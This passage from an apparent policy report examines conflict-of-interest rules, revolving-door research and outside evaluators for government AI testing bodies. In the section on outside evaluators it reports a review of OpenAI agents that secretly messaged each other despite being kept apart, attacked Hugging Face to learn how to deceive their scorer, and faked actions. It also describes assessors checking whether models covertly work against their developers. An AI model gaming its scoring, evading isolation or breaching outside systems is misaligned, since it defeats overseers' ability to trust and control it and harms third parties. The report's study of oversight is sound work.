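Britain leaves more to the employer. Under the *Civil Service Management Code*, civil servants must declare shares that they or their close family hold if they could use their official position to benefit those holdings. They must follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing the shares, and may not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. "Could affect" is a looser test than "direct and predictable", so it might cover more of the engineer's work at AISI. But AISI has no regulatory powers, and it is unclear how many of its tests count as decisions.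 Breaking the code is normally a disciplinary matter. Britain does not appear to offer civil servants any tax relief on forced sales.

In 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, became chair of the Taskforce that preceded AISI. The government announced that he would give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other AI products are based) or worked on their safety.

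The EU's rule may be the strictest for someone with a large stake. Article 11 of the Staff Regulations requires an EU institution to examine a candidate's interests before hiring her, and staff need permission to accept outside pay. Article 11a bars them from handling matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, and from keeping such an interest in any company under the institution's authority. Since the AI Office supervises developers on the Commission's behalf, the engineer would probably have to sell her shares in A even if she never worked on its models.

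These articles also apply to contract staff. In its recruitment call for 2027, the European Commission tells applicants in a single sentence that the posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. A researcher with $2 million in private shares would want to know much more before applying.

### Who can be lent to a government

A secondment could spare a recruit some of these difficulties, because she keeps her old job and perhaps her old salary. But it worsens the conflict of interest, because she still works for the company or expects to return to it. Governments therefore limit which organizations can lend them staff.

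| Arrangement | Who can come | Who pays the salary | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, state and local governments, federal research centres and some nonprofits | The lender, the agency or both | 2 years, extendable to 4 |
| US special government employee | Anyone an agency appoints to temporary duties | The agency or nobody; an outside employer may keep paying | 130 days in any 365 |
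| US Tech Force | Technologists, including managers on leave from companies | The agency | About 2 years |
| UK secondment | Staff of companies, universities and other organisations | Usually the home employer, which the department may reimburse | 2 years |
| EU seconded national expert | Mainly staff of public administrations and international organisations | The home employer; the Commission pays allowances | 4 years, exceptionally 6 |

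Frontier developers can't lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act because it excludes for-profit companies, but a university could lend a machine-learning professor to CAISI. She would have to follow sections 208 and 209 like a federal employee, though section 209 would not stop the university from continuing to pay her under the agreement.

The administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies. Its corporate partners, which included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, can put forward engineering managers, who take leave and become federal employees. They then fall under both sections, so the company can't pay their salaries while they serve. If the company promises to take them back, its financial interests also count as theirs, even if they own no shares. A manager on leave from OpenAI could therefore modernise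 a tax system, but could hardly help CAISI write standards for frontier developers. CAISI does not appear to have announced any recruits from the scheme.

The rules are less strict for academics. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) include one that lets employees on leave from universities work on general rules that affect their university no differently from others. People on leave from companies do not seem to have an equivalent. The difference makes sense if the aim is to keep commercial interests out of rule-making, but it favours people who are less likely to have trained a frontier model.

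Sections 208 and 209 generally don't cover CAISI's guest researchers if they aren't federal employees, so the safeguards have to come from their agreements. NIST included no conflict-of-interest terms in its December 2025 appeal for experts.

British departments can take secondees directly from companies, and Transformer reports that the former science department offered fellowships to encourage year-long secondments from industry. Secondees normally have to declare their interests and follow the same standards of conduct as civil servants. AISI does not appear to publish a list of its secondees or their employers, so outsiders can't tell whether any come from companies whose models it tests.

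The Commission can take experts on secondment from outside the public sector only by exception, and then normally from non-profit universities or research organisations. An AI specialist from a national regulator could join the AI Office on secondment, but an engineer from Mistral could not.

### What a secondee can take back

A secondee may learn which attacks defeat a rival's safeguards, or how the government plans to test the next generation of models. In the United States, federal employees commit a crime if they disclose companies' trade secrets without authority, and ethics rules bar them from using non-public information for private gain. British and EU secondees must also keep what they learn confidential, even after they return to their employers.

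These duties protect documents better than ideas. An engineer who has seen a rival's training method fail can't forget it, and she may avoid the same mistake without disclosing what she saw. A US law lets companies lend staff to the Defense Department and keep paying them, but it bars those employees from access to trade secrets or other non-public information of commercial value to their own company.

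A testing body that relied on voluntary access would need such a restriction even if no law required it. If an employee of Developer A worked on AISI's tests of Developer B, B would have good reason to stop sharing its unreleased models. A secondee from a developer is therefore most useful for work that doesn't involve any company's secrets, such as building general test software or teaching officials how training runs go wrong.

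### David Sacks's waivers

The best-documented dispute over these rules concerns David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He served unpaid as a special government employee, so he could stay at his firm, Craft Ventures. He made policy rather than testing models, but he needed waivers under the same section 208.

Sacks and his firm sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, according to Michigan Public (2025).

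The White House gave him one waiver for crypto and another for AI. The Lever reported that the crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, let him work on matters "of general applicability" to the digital asset industry. The restriction on that same category of matters would keep the engineer from writing standards for five developers.

In late 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to TheWrap. The newspaper noted that his public filings did not give the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes or the dates he sold the others. It concluded that he had positioned himself to benefit personally from his government role.

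Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked the objective analysis such documents need. Lawmakers objected in a letter to OGE, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that the public could not check the crypto waiver's facts because Sacks's full financial disclosure was secret. Trump had dismissed OGE's Senate-confirmed director a month before that waiver.

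Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks denied he stood to benefit. A White House spokeswoman said he had dealt with potential conflicts before he started. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised Sacks's understanding of AI. Allies would take that praise as evidence that expertise matters in the job, though critics would point out that OpenAI had much to gain from the policies Sacks favoured.

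The number of investments is a poor measure of the conflict, because many of the 449 companies probably have little to do with frontier AI and a venture firm can hold hundreds of tiny stakes. But the count mattered because the values were missing. The legal test is whether an interest is too small to affect someone's judgement, which nobody can check without knowing its size. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Sacks's decisions favoured his investments, though it does show that the administration could approve a very broad waiver without giving outsiders enough information to assess it.

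Sacks's time limit was also in dispute. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) published on 17 September, lawmakers calculated that he would have used up his 130 days by 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The cap counts only days worked, so someone who works two and a half days a week can serve all year without exceeding it, and a record of Sacks's working days would be needed to tell whether he stayed within it. He left the role in March 2026, saying he had reached the limit, and became co-chair of the president's advisory council on science and technology, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*.

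Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed a bill that would require OGE's agreement for such waivers, broaden recusal requirements and make disclosures like his public. Requiring OGE's agreement would help most, because the people who want to appoint an adviser now also decide whether his investments matter. It would help less if a president could replace OGE's director.

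### How strict should the rules be?

Supporters of looser rules argue that strict rules exclude the people who know most. The researchers with the most recent experience of training frontier models are also the most likely to hold large stakes that they can't sell. If they have to give up half their work or wait a year for a buyback, many will stay where they are, and the body will hire people who have no conflicts because they have never worked at a developer.

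The argument for strict rules is that a reviewer's judgement is unreliable if it depends on which company's shares she owns. Much of alignment review involves close calls, such as whether a suspicious result deserves another week of testing. A reviewer with $2 million at stake could favour her old company in dozens of these decisions without lying or even noticing her bias. Even when she was right, other developers and the public would have reason to doubt her.

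I don't think these positions conflict as much as they seem to, because much of what deters recruits is the difficulty of complying.

Selling the shares removes the financial conflict without any loss of expertise. Governments could therefore require a sale but make it cheaper by extending the tax relief to every common kind of equity and agreeing with developers on a quick, routine way to sell.

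The year of recusal from a former employer disrupts a body's work much less if it hires from several companies. If a body has ten testers, two from each of five developers, and all have sold their shares, eight can work on any given model. A body whose only three such experts all came from the same company has no one with inside experience to review that company's work for a year. Small bodies such as CAISI and the AI Office's safety unit are closer to the second case, so they have more need to let a recent hire explain her former company's methods to colleagues while someone else makes the judgement. In the United States, even that would probably need her agency's authorisation.

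None of these rules bars someone just for having worked at a developer. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI, reportedly over his time at Anthropic, went further than the rules require.

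## Do moves between AI companies and government weaken oversight?

Removing Collin Burns from CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic would have protected the agency's work only if people judge a former employer's models too favorably. Critics of the revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the bodies that oversee it, more often worry that officials will go easy on a company because they hope to work there next. Either problem could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Economists have looked for both problems among patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank supervisors, with mixed results.

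### What each theory predicts

| Who moves | Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who leave for industry | Leniency: they want to please possible employers | They treat future and likely employers better than other companies, especially when those companies are hiring |
| Officials who leave for industry | Reputation: employers value skill and rigour | They have tougher records than officials who stay, especially if their new employer needs someone who knows the regulator's work |
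| Recruits from industry | Sympathy: they share the industry's outlook | They are softer than their colleagues, most of all on their old employer |
| Recruits from industry | Knowledge: they know where problems hide | They find more faults than their colleagues do |

A less flattering version of the reputation theory is that officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay to hire someone who understands them.

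An official might be thorough with most companies to build her reputation, but lenient with the one she wants to join. Her average toughness therefore doesn't show whether she favours a prospective employer.

### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where one examiner decides each application and many examiners leave to join the law firms that file them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. In simplified form, they model a decision as

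*y* = *θx* + *m*,

where *y* is the protection the examiner grants a firm, *x* is how much she wants to work there, and *m* is what she thinks the application deserves. If *θ* is above zero, her job hopes are affecting her decisions. The difficulty is that nobody can observe *x*, and it may be linked to *m*, since an examiner might want to join a firm precisely because it sends her good applications.

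Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure compares each examiner's own decisions across firms and adjusts for differences in the quality of firms' applications. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not have chosen easy ones.

Other results are hard to explain by honest admiration. Examiners were also generous to other firms in their future employer's postal district, and they might well have applied to those firms too. They favoured their future employers by 16 percentage points in years of strong private hiring and by 7.4 points in weak years. Only examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university. The patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

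Overall, though, the patents granted by examiners who left received slightly more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left seem to have been good at the job except where they had something to gain. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that the government should ban such moves, because the prospect of a better job may attract good examiners and make them work harder. They cannot tell from their data whether that benefit outweighs the leniency.

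### Lawyers at the SEC

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found roughly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They followed 336 trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive.

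Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28% higher when the future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the 50th. But some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington or went to firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

The same researchers also studied people who arrive from industry. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, recruits from private law firms got about the same results as other lawyers. This doesn't support the fear that led to Burns losing his job, but the effects of sympathy for industry and knowledge of it could have cancelled each other out. The recruits had also worked for law firms, not for the companies under investigation.

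The study's main limitation is that it covers only cases the SEC brought. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could drop an investigation before anyone filed charges, and *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found some evidence of leniency at that stage. US law restricts what better-paid officials can do after they leave, but the SEC was exempt until 2013. When the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the salary threshold lost some of their outside opportunities and began to bring more enforcement actions. If the hope of outside jobs had been making them rigorous, they should have brought fewer.

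The findings are compatible if SEC lawyers litigate aggressively in the cases they bring but bring too few. Cox and Thomas called the research on SEC staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites* (2019). Evidence from the wider government is also mixed. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that federal regulators who had moved between the public and private sectors enforced rules more strictly than those who hadn't, but Kalmenovitz's other study points towards leniency.

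### Bank regulators and the firms that hire them

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They compared moves in and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. When enforcement was heavy, slightly more supervisors left and many more joined. If supervisors earned bank jobs by going easy on banks, fewer should have left at those times.

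This fits the idea that people join a regulator to learn the rules and then sell what they know. But a regulator that issues many orders needs more staff regardless of anyone's motives, and statewide totals cannot show whether an individual supervisor spared a particular bank. Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve".

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors may have expected either favours or better management. In the next quarter, firm-specific volatility in the share price fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firms were also more likely to have a chief risk officer. The researchers found little sign of lower fines or less enforcement in the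 two years before or after the hire.

Better management is therefore the more likely explanation. However, Shive and Forster could observe only public enforcement actions, so they conclude only that any favours were not flagrant. A firm may also hire a former regulator after deciding to take fewer risks, in which case the new executive did not cause the change.

### How much of this applies to AI?

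The patent study is the most worrying for AI. Examiners favoured firms that might hire them as well as those that later did, and nearly every company whose models AISI and CAISI test is one their staff might want to join. Testers also have fewer potential employers than patent examiners, who can apply to hundreds of other law firms if they annoy one. A tester who annoys one of five frontier developers loses a fifth of the best-paid openings. Patent examiners were most generous when firms were hiring heavily, as frontier developers are now.

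But a patent is valuable as soon as the examiner grants it, and her supervisor's review is usually a formality. AISI and CAISI cannot approve or forbid a model, and their staff generally test in teams. A lenient tester could offer only smaller favours, such as ending a search for vulnerabilities early or softening a sentence in a report. These favours would be hard to detect, because nobody else would know about a flaw the tester didn't look for.

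The reputation theory may apply better to AI than to finance. An SEC lawyer who joins a defence firm changes sides, but AI developers employ their own people to attack their models, so a tester who joins one does much the same job as before. Breaking a company's safeguards is therefore a good way to impress it. The company has less reason to admire an official who concludes that it should not release a model, since that conclusion costs it money and shows no unusual skill. Testers might therefore be rigorous about finding vulnerabilities but reluctant to advise against a release, though nobody seems to have tested this.

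The SEC and bank studies are most relevant to the AI Office, which can impose penalties. Its staff learn how the AI Act works in practice, and companies will pay for that knowledge. AISI and CAISI issue no fines or orders, so researchers could not measure their toughness in the same way. Shive and Forster's results give some hope that former overseers make their new employers more careful. But those results came from firms that hired from their own regulators, and the results were mostly stronger for regulators that monitor risk.

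A study of AI testers may never be as good as the patent study. Suppose a body passed 63% of models, the proportion of patent applications that succeeded, and its staff favoured future employers by 8.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that bias at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 470 decisions on future employers and another 470 on other companies. A body that judged 30 models a year would take more than 30 years to make that many decisions. Researchers would also miss any leniency that testers showed equally to every developer, because they could only detect differences in how companies were treated.

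### What the law stops leavers from doing

American law mostly limits whom former officials may contact, not where they may work. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that the rules focus on former officials who represent others before their old colleagues. Britain and the EU can also delay or block a former official's new job.

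| Who | Restriction | How long |
|---|---|---|
| US: all federal executive staff | No lobbying the government about a specific case or contract they worked on | Permanent |
| US: senior staff | No contact with their former agency to seek official action | 1 year |
| UK: ministers and senior officials | Must seek advice or approval for new jobs, which may bring a waiting period or a lobbying ban | 2 years |
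| UK: other officials | Need approval in certain cases, for instance if they dealt with the employer or saw its competitors' secrets | Usually 1 year |
| EU: all staff | Must report new jobs; their institution can forbid those that conflict with its interests and relate to their last three years' work | 2 years |
| EU: senior staff | Normally no lobbying former colleagues on matters they were responsible for | 1 year |

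The American rules come from a federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207. A CAISI scientist could join a developer immediately after leaving the agency, as long as, once job talks began, she stopped working on matters that affected the company. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* lists this recusal among the federal requirements.

The one-year ban on contact probably wouldn't apply to her. It covers staff whose basic salary reaches a threshold that rises with senior officials' pay. Kalmenovitz and colleagues put the threshold at $172,400 in 2021. Basic salary excludes the supplement for local living costs, and without it NIST's top scientific band probably ends at about $164,000, below even the 2021 threshold. The ban also has an exception for scientific and technical information, so even someone senior enough to be covered could sometimes explain a test result to former colleagues.

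In October 2025, the British government closed the committee that oversaw its business appointment rules, after years of complaints that the committee could not enforce its advice. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on the most senior officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over its work on ministers. Ministers who seriously break the rules may now have to repay their severance pay, but penalties remain weak for those who received none. Many of AISI's testers would need approval to join a developer, because they have tested its models or seen its rivals' unreleased ones.

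Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, which also applies to contract staff, lets the Commission forbid former employees from taking certain jobs. If the Commission doesn't answer within 30 working days, the former employee may take the job. The rule could be harsh on the AI Office's contract specialists, because when their six years run out, the Commission could forbid the jobs they are best qualified to do.

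### Who has moved

In September 2026 Matt Clifford resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, because he was joining Anthropic. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) calls him the architect of Britain's AI strategy. An MP had raised a possible conflict of interest, and Clifford said he was stepping down so the new job would not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The chair of a parliamentary committee said questions remained.

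His resignation ended the overlap between the two jobs, but it left open whether the prospect of working for a developer had influenced his earlier advice to the government. There appears to be no public evidence that it did. The action plan he wrote for ministers in January 2025 recommended expanding AISI, which suggests he wasn't trying to weaken testing. But Anthropic also supports government testing, so the recommendation doesn't prove his independence. Better evidence would be the date he first discussed a job and whether his advice changed afterwards.

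Other moves have attracted similar suspicion. Rishi Sunak, whose government set up AISI's predecessor, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. As a condition, he could not lobby the British government until July 2026, two years after he left office. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI around the end of 2025, almost a decade after he left the Treasury and long after he had any power over AI policy. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute that became CAISI, also went to Anthropic. While she was director, the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024. A critic who claimed that she had favoured Anthropic would need evidence that it got better terms or gentler tests than OpenAI.

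Others have moved from companies to government. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was still AISI's chief technology officer when it published its unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra, which is slight evidence against the sympathy theory. But one report doesn't show that AISI treats all developers alike, and Leung may have had little to do with it.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, worked for Scale AI between his two spells in government, and CAISI later produced the DualChem test with Scale. This connection is a reason to ask whether he took part in choosing the company, but it isn't evidence of favouritism without signs that CAISI passed over a better partner or accepted poor work.

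Most lists of moves also leave out people who did not join a developer. For example, the best-known researchers who left AISI in 2026 went to nonprofits. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* traced the careers of 27 former chief AI officers and concluded that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers. This suggests federal AI posts are not generally a route into a new industry. But chief AI officers manage their own agencies' use of AI and do not test frontier models, so few would have had a favour to offer a developer. AISI, CAISI and the AI Office could provide more relevant evidence by publishing where their technical staff go after leaving, without naming individuals.

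### What would a longer cooling-off period cost?

A cooling-off period bars former officials from taking certain jobs or contacting certain people for a set time after they leave government. A longer period reduces the reward for leniency but makes government jobs less attractive. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated both effects for the American one-year ban. In their model, extending it to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of federal workers by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. *Closing the Revolving Door*, Drexel LeBow's summary of the same research, says abolition would increase leniency by almost 3%, so the estimates depend on the version of the model.

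These numbers, which make a longer ban look cheap, are for a ban on contact across the whole federal government. A ban on working for frontier developers would cost an AI researcher much more. Someone who could earn $1 million a year at a developer gives up about $1.6 million by spending two years on CAISI's top salary. If she then had to spend a year at a nonprofit on $300,000, she would lose another $700,000, raising the cost of the move by over 40%. Her knowledge of how developers train their models would also be three years old when she returned.

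Such a ban would hurt recruitment for "tours of duty" most, because people who accept them usually expect to go back. It might also worsen existing retention problems. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than other bank regulators. The share of all recruits who stayed at least three years fell from about 88% of those who started in 1988 to 64% of those who started two decades later.

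Officials also find ways around bans that apply only above a certain level of pay. In the agencies where Kalmenovitz and colleagues found this behaviour, about half the staff kept their pay just below the threshold, giving up around $6,400 a year on average. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff.

A testing body could get much of the protection at a lower cost by taking an employee off all developers' models as soon as she starts looking for a job at any developer. It could then give her other work or pay her to stay at home. Six months' full pay at CAISI's top salary would be about $99,000. A paid break before she leaves would also give some of the confidential information she holds time to go out of date, without taking away the job she hopes to return to.

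Patent examiners had so much room to be lenient partly because their supervisors barely checked their work. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that stronger internal controls may achieve more than tougher rules on leaving for industry. An AI testing body could have a second tester, with no ties to the developer, repeat a sample of the tests and decide independently whether the first tester stopped too soon.

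## Can outside evaluators and auditors fill the gap?

A small testing body may have no second tester without ties to the developer, so it may have to borrow one. Governments can borrow experts in several ways, which differ mainly in who controls the expert.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who grants access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | The Commission, for particular tasks | The Commission can compel the developer | The AI Office |
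| Independent experts under Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission can compel the developer | The Commission |
| Contracted evaluation | The government | The government | The developer, unless the law compels it | The government, which may publish it |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Evaluator and developer agree | Mostly donors; developers may give free use of models | The developer | The developer, then the public, often with redactions |
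| Evaluator embedded in a company | The developer | Not settled | The developer | The developer, and the public in part |
| Licensed or registered auditor | Usually the developer, from those the state admits | Usually the developer | The developer, on terms the law sets | Depends on the law |

The EU's arrangements give officials the most control. The AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 and 92. The experts the Commission appoints may come from the panel or elsewhere. But the independence rule excludes developers' current employees, so the panel has to recruit people with recent experience of training models from the same small group as the AI Office.

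Regulators can hire contractors for a particular piece of work. In 2025 the AI Office offered about €9 million for contractors to help it test models for systemic risks. Contractors don't have to apply EU pay scales or nationality rules to each employee, but they may take much of what they learn with them when the contract ends.

Nonprofits such as METR choose much of their own work, but developers decide whether to give them access. METR's review of the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented example of what these nonprofits can do when a developer grants access.

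### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

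OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. At first it gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, including the agents' private reasoning. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

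The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They soon worked out how to produce the codes that would prove a successful hack, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the codes. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

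OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The reviewers describe a more worrying motive. They say many of the agents already thought their tasks were impossible and wanted a general way to deceive the scorer. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained actions the agents had faked, though all the fakes the team found were small tests.

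The limits were just as important for anyone deciding whether OpenAI's training was safe:

- The team could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Nobody could therefore test how it would have behaved in other circumstances.
- The agreed period ended on 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date, but the team did not investigate either.
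- The team had also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

The review therefore gave a good account of what happened over a few days. A regulator would also want to know whether it could happen again, but most of the evidence on that was outside the review's scope.

### When the company sets the terms

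OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but not their main conclusions.

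A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could end the arrangement or not invite the reviewers next time. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. METR's main safeguard was a statement at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers could learn from this how much the redactions mattered, but only if they trusted METR.

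Developers promised much more access that autumn. On 12 September, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models' alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would also have "independent evaluators with employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

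OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come mainly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; they may speak freely only to approved staff |
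| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, and less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |

Apollo's visit alone comes to about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face review. But the assessors don't have the access an employee has. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR, in a report republished as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although such checks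 were a central part of Amodei's proposal. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

OpenAI's staff may also hesitate to speak up about problems they notice. In October the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the firings give other employees a reason to keep quiet.

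OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. These protections are useful, and OpenAI had no legal duty to offer them. Still, a government can't send any of these teams to investigate a concern, and it has no assurance of seeing more than the public does.

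### Who picks and pays the auditor

California and Illinois adopted laws in 2026 that use licensed or registered auditors. Under such schemes, the state decides who is qualified, and the developer usually hires a qualified auditor. The risk of losing a licence gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but she also has a reason to please the developer, which can hire someone else the next year.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random group of these factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard,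 and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

A legislature could copy most of this for AI by charging developers a fee and letting a public body assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An engineer with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions again, but whoever repeats an alignment test has to judge whether the first auditor tested for the right things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties assess developers' safety and security practices as well as their models, which takes a wider range of skills than testing models alone.

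### What happened with the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work for the FAA while Boeing paid and managed them, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. Air travel became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated this work.

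Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The US transport department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one go from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. In a second report in 2021, the inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

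In 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had similarly found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA office had too few specialists, and the panel saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the regulator.

More expertise at the FAA would not have solved everything. A US House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. But MCAS shows how delegation fails when the regulator doesn't know enough. The FAA had to decide which systems were risky enough to need its own review, and for MCAS it relied on what Boeing had told it. An AI regulator that let a developer or its chosen auditor review a training run would face the same decision, with far less experience of past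 failures to guide it.

A government that hires independent experts avoids Boeing's conflict of interest but still has to judge the experts, so the used car problem moves from developers to evaluators. Suppose a careful evaluator has a power of discrimination (*d* in the earlier formula) of 0.6, while a careless one has 0.1 and charges half as much. An official who can't tell them apart will probably choose the cheaper one. If the penalty for poor safety work is €100 million, that choice cuts the developer's incentive to do the work properly from €60 million to €10 million.

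The official could avoid this with a smaller staff than the evaluator's. A handful of people who have run such tests could decide what to ask, compare bids and repeat a sample of the results. They would also notice, for example, that a report on the Hugging Face attack can't show that the problem is fixed if it leaves out the model's training.

### A national AI laboratory

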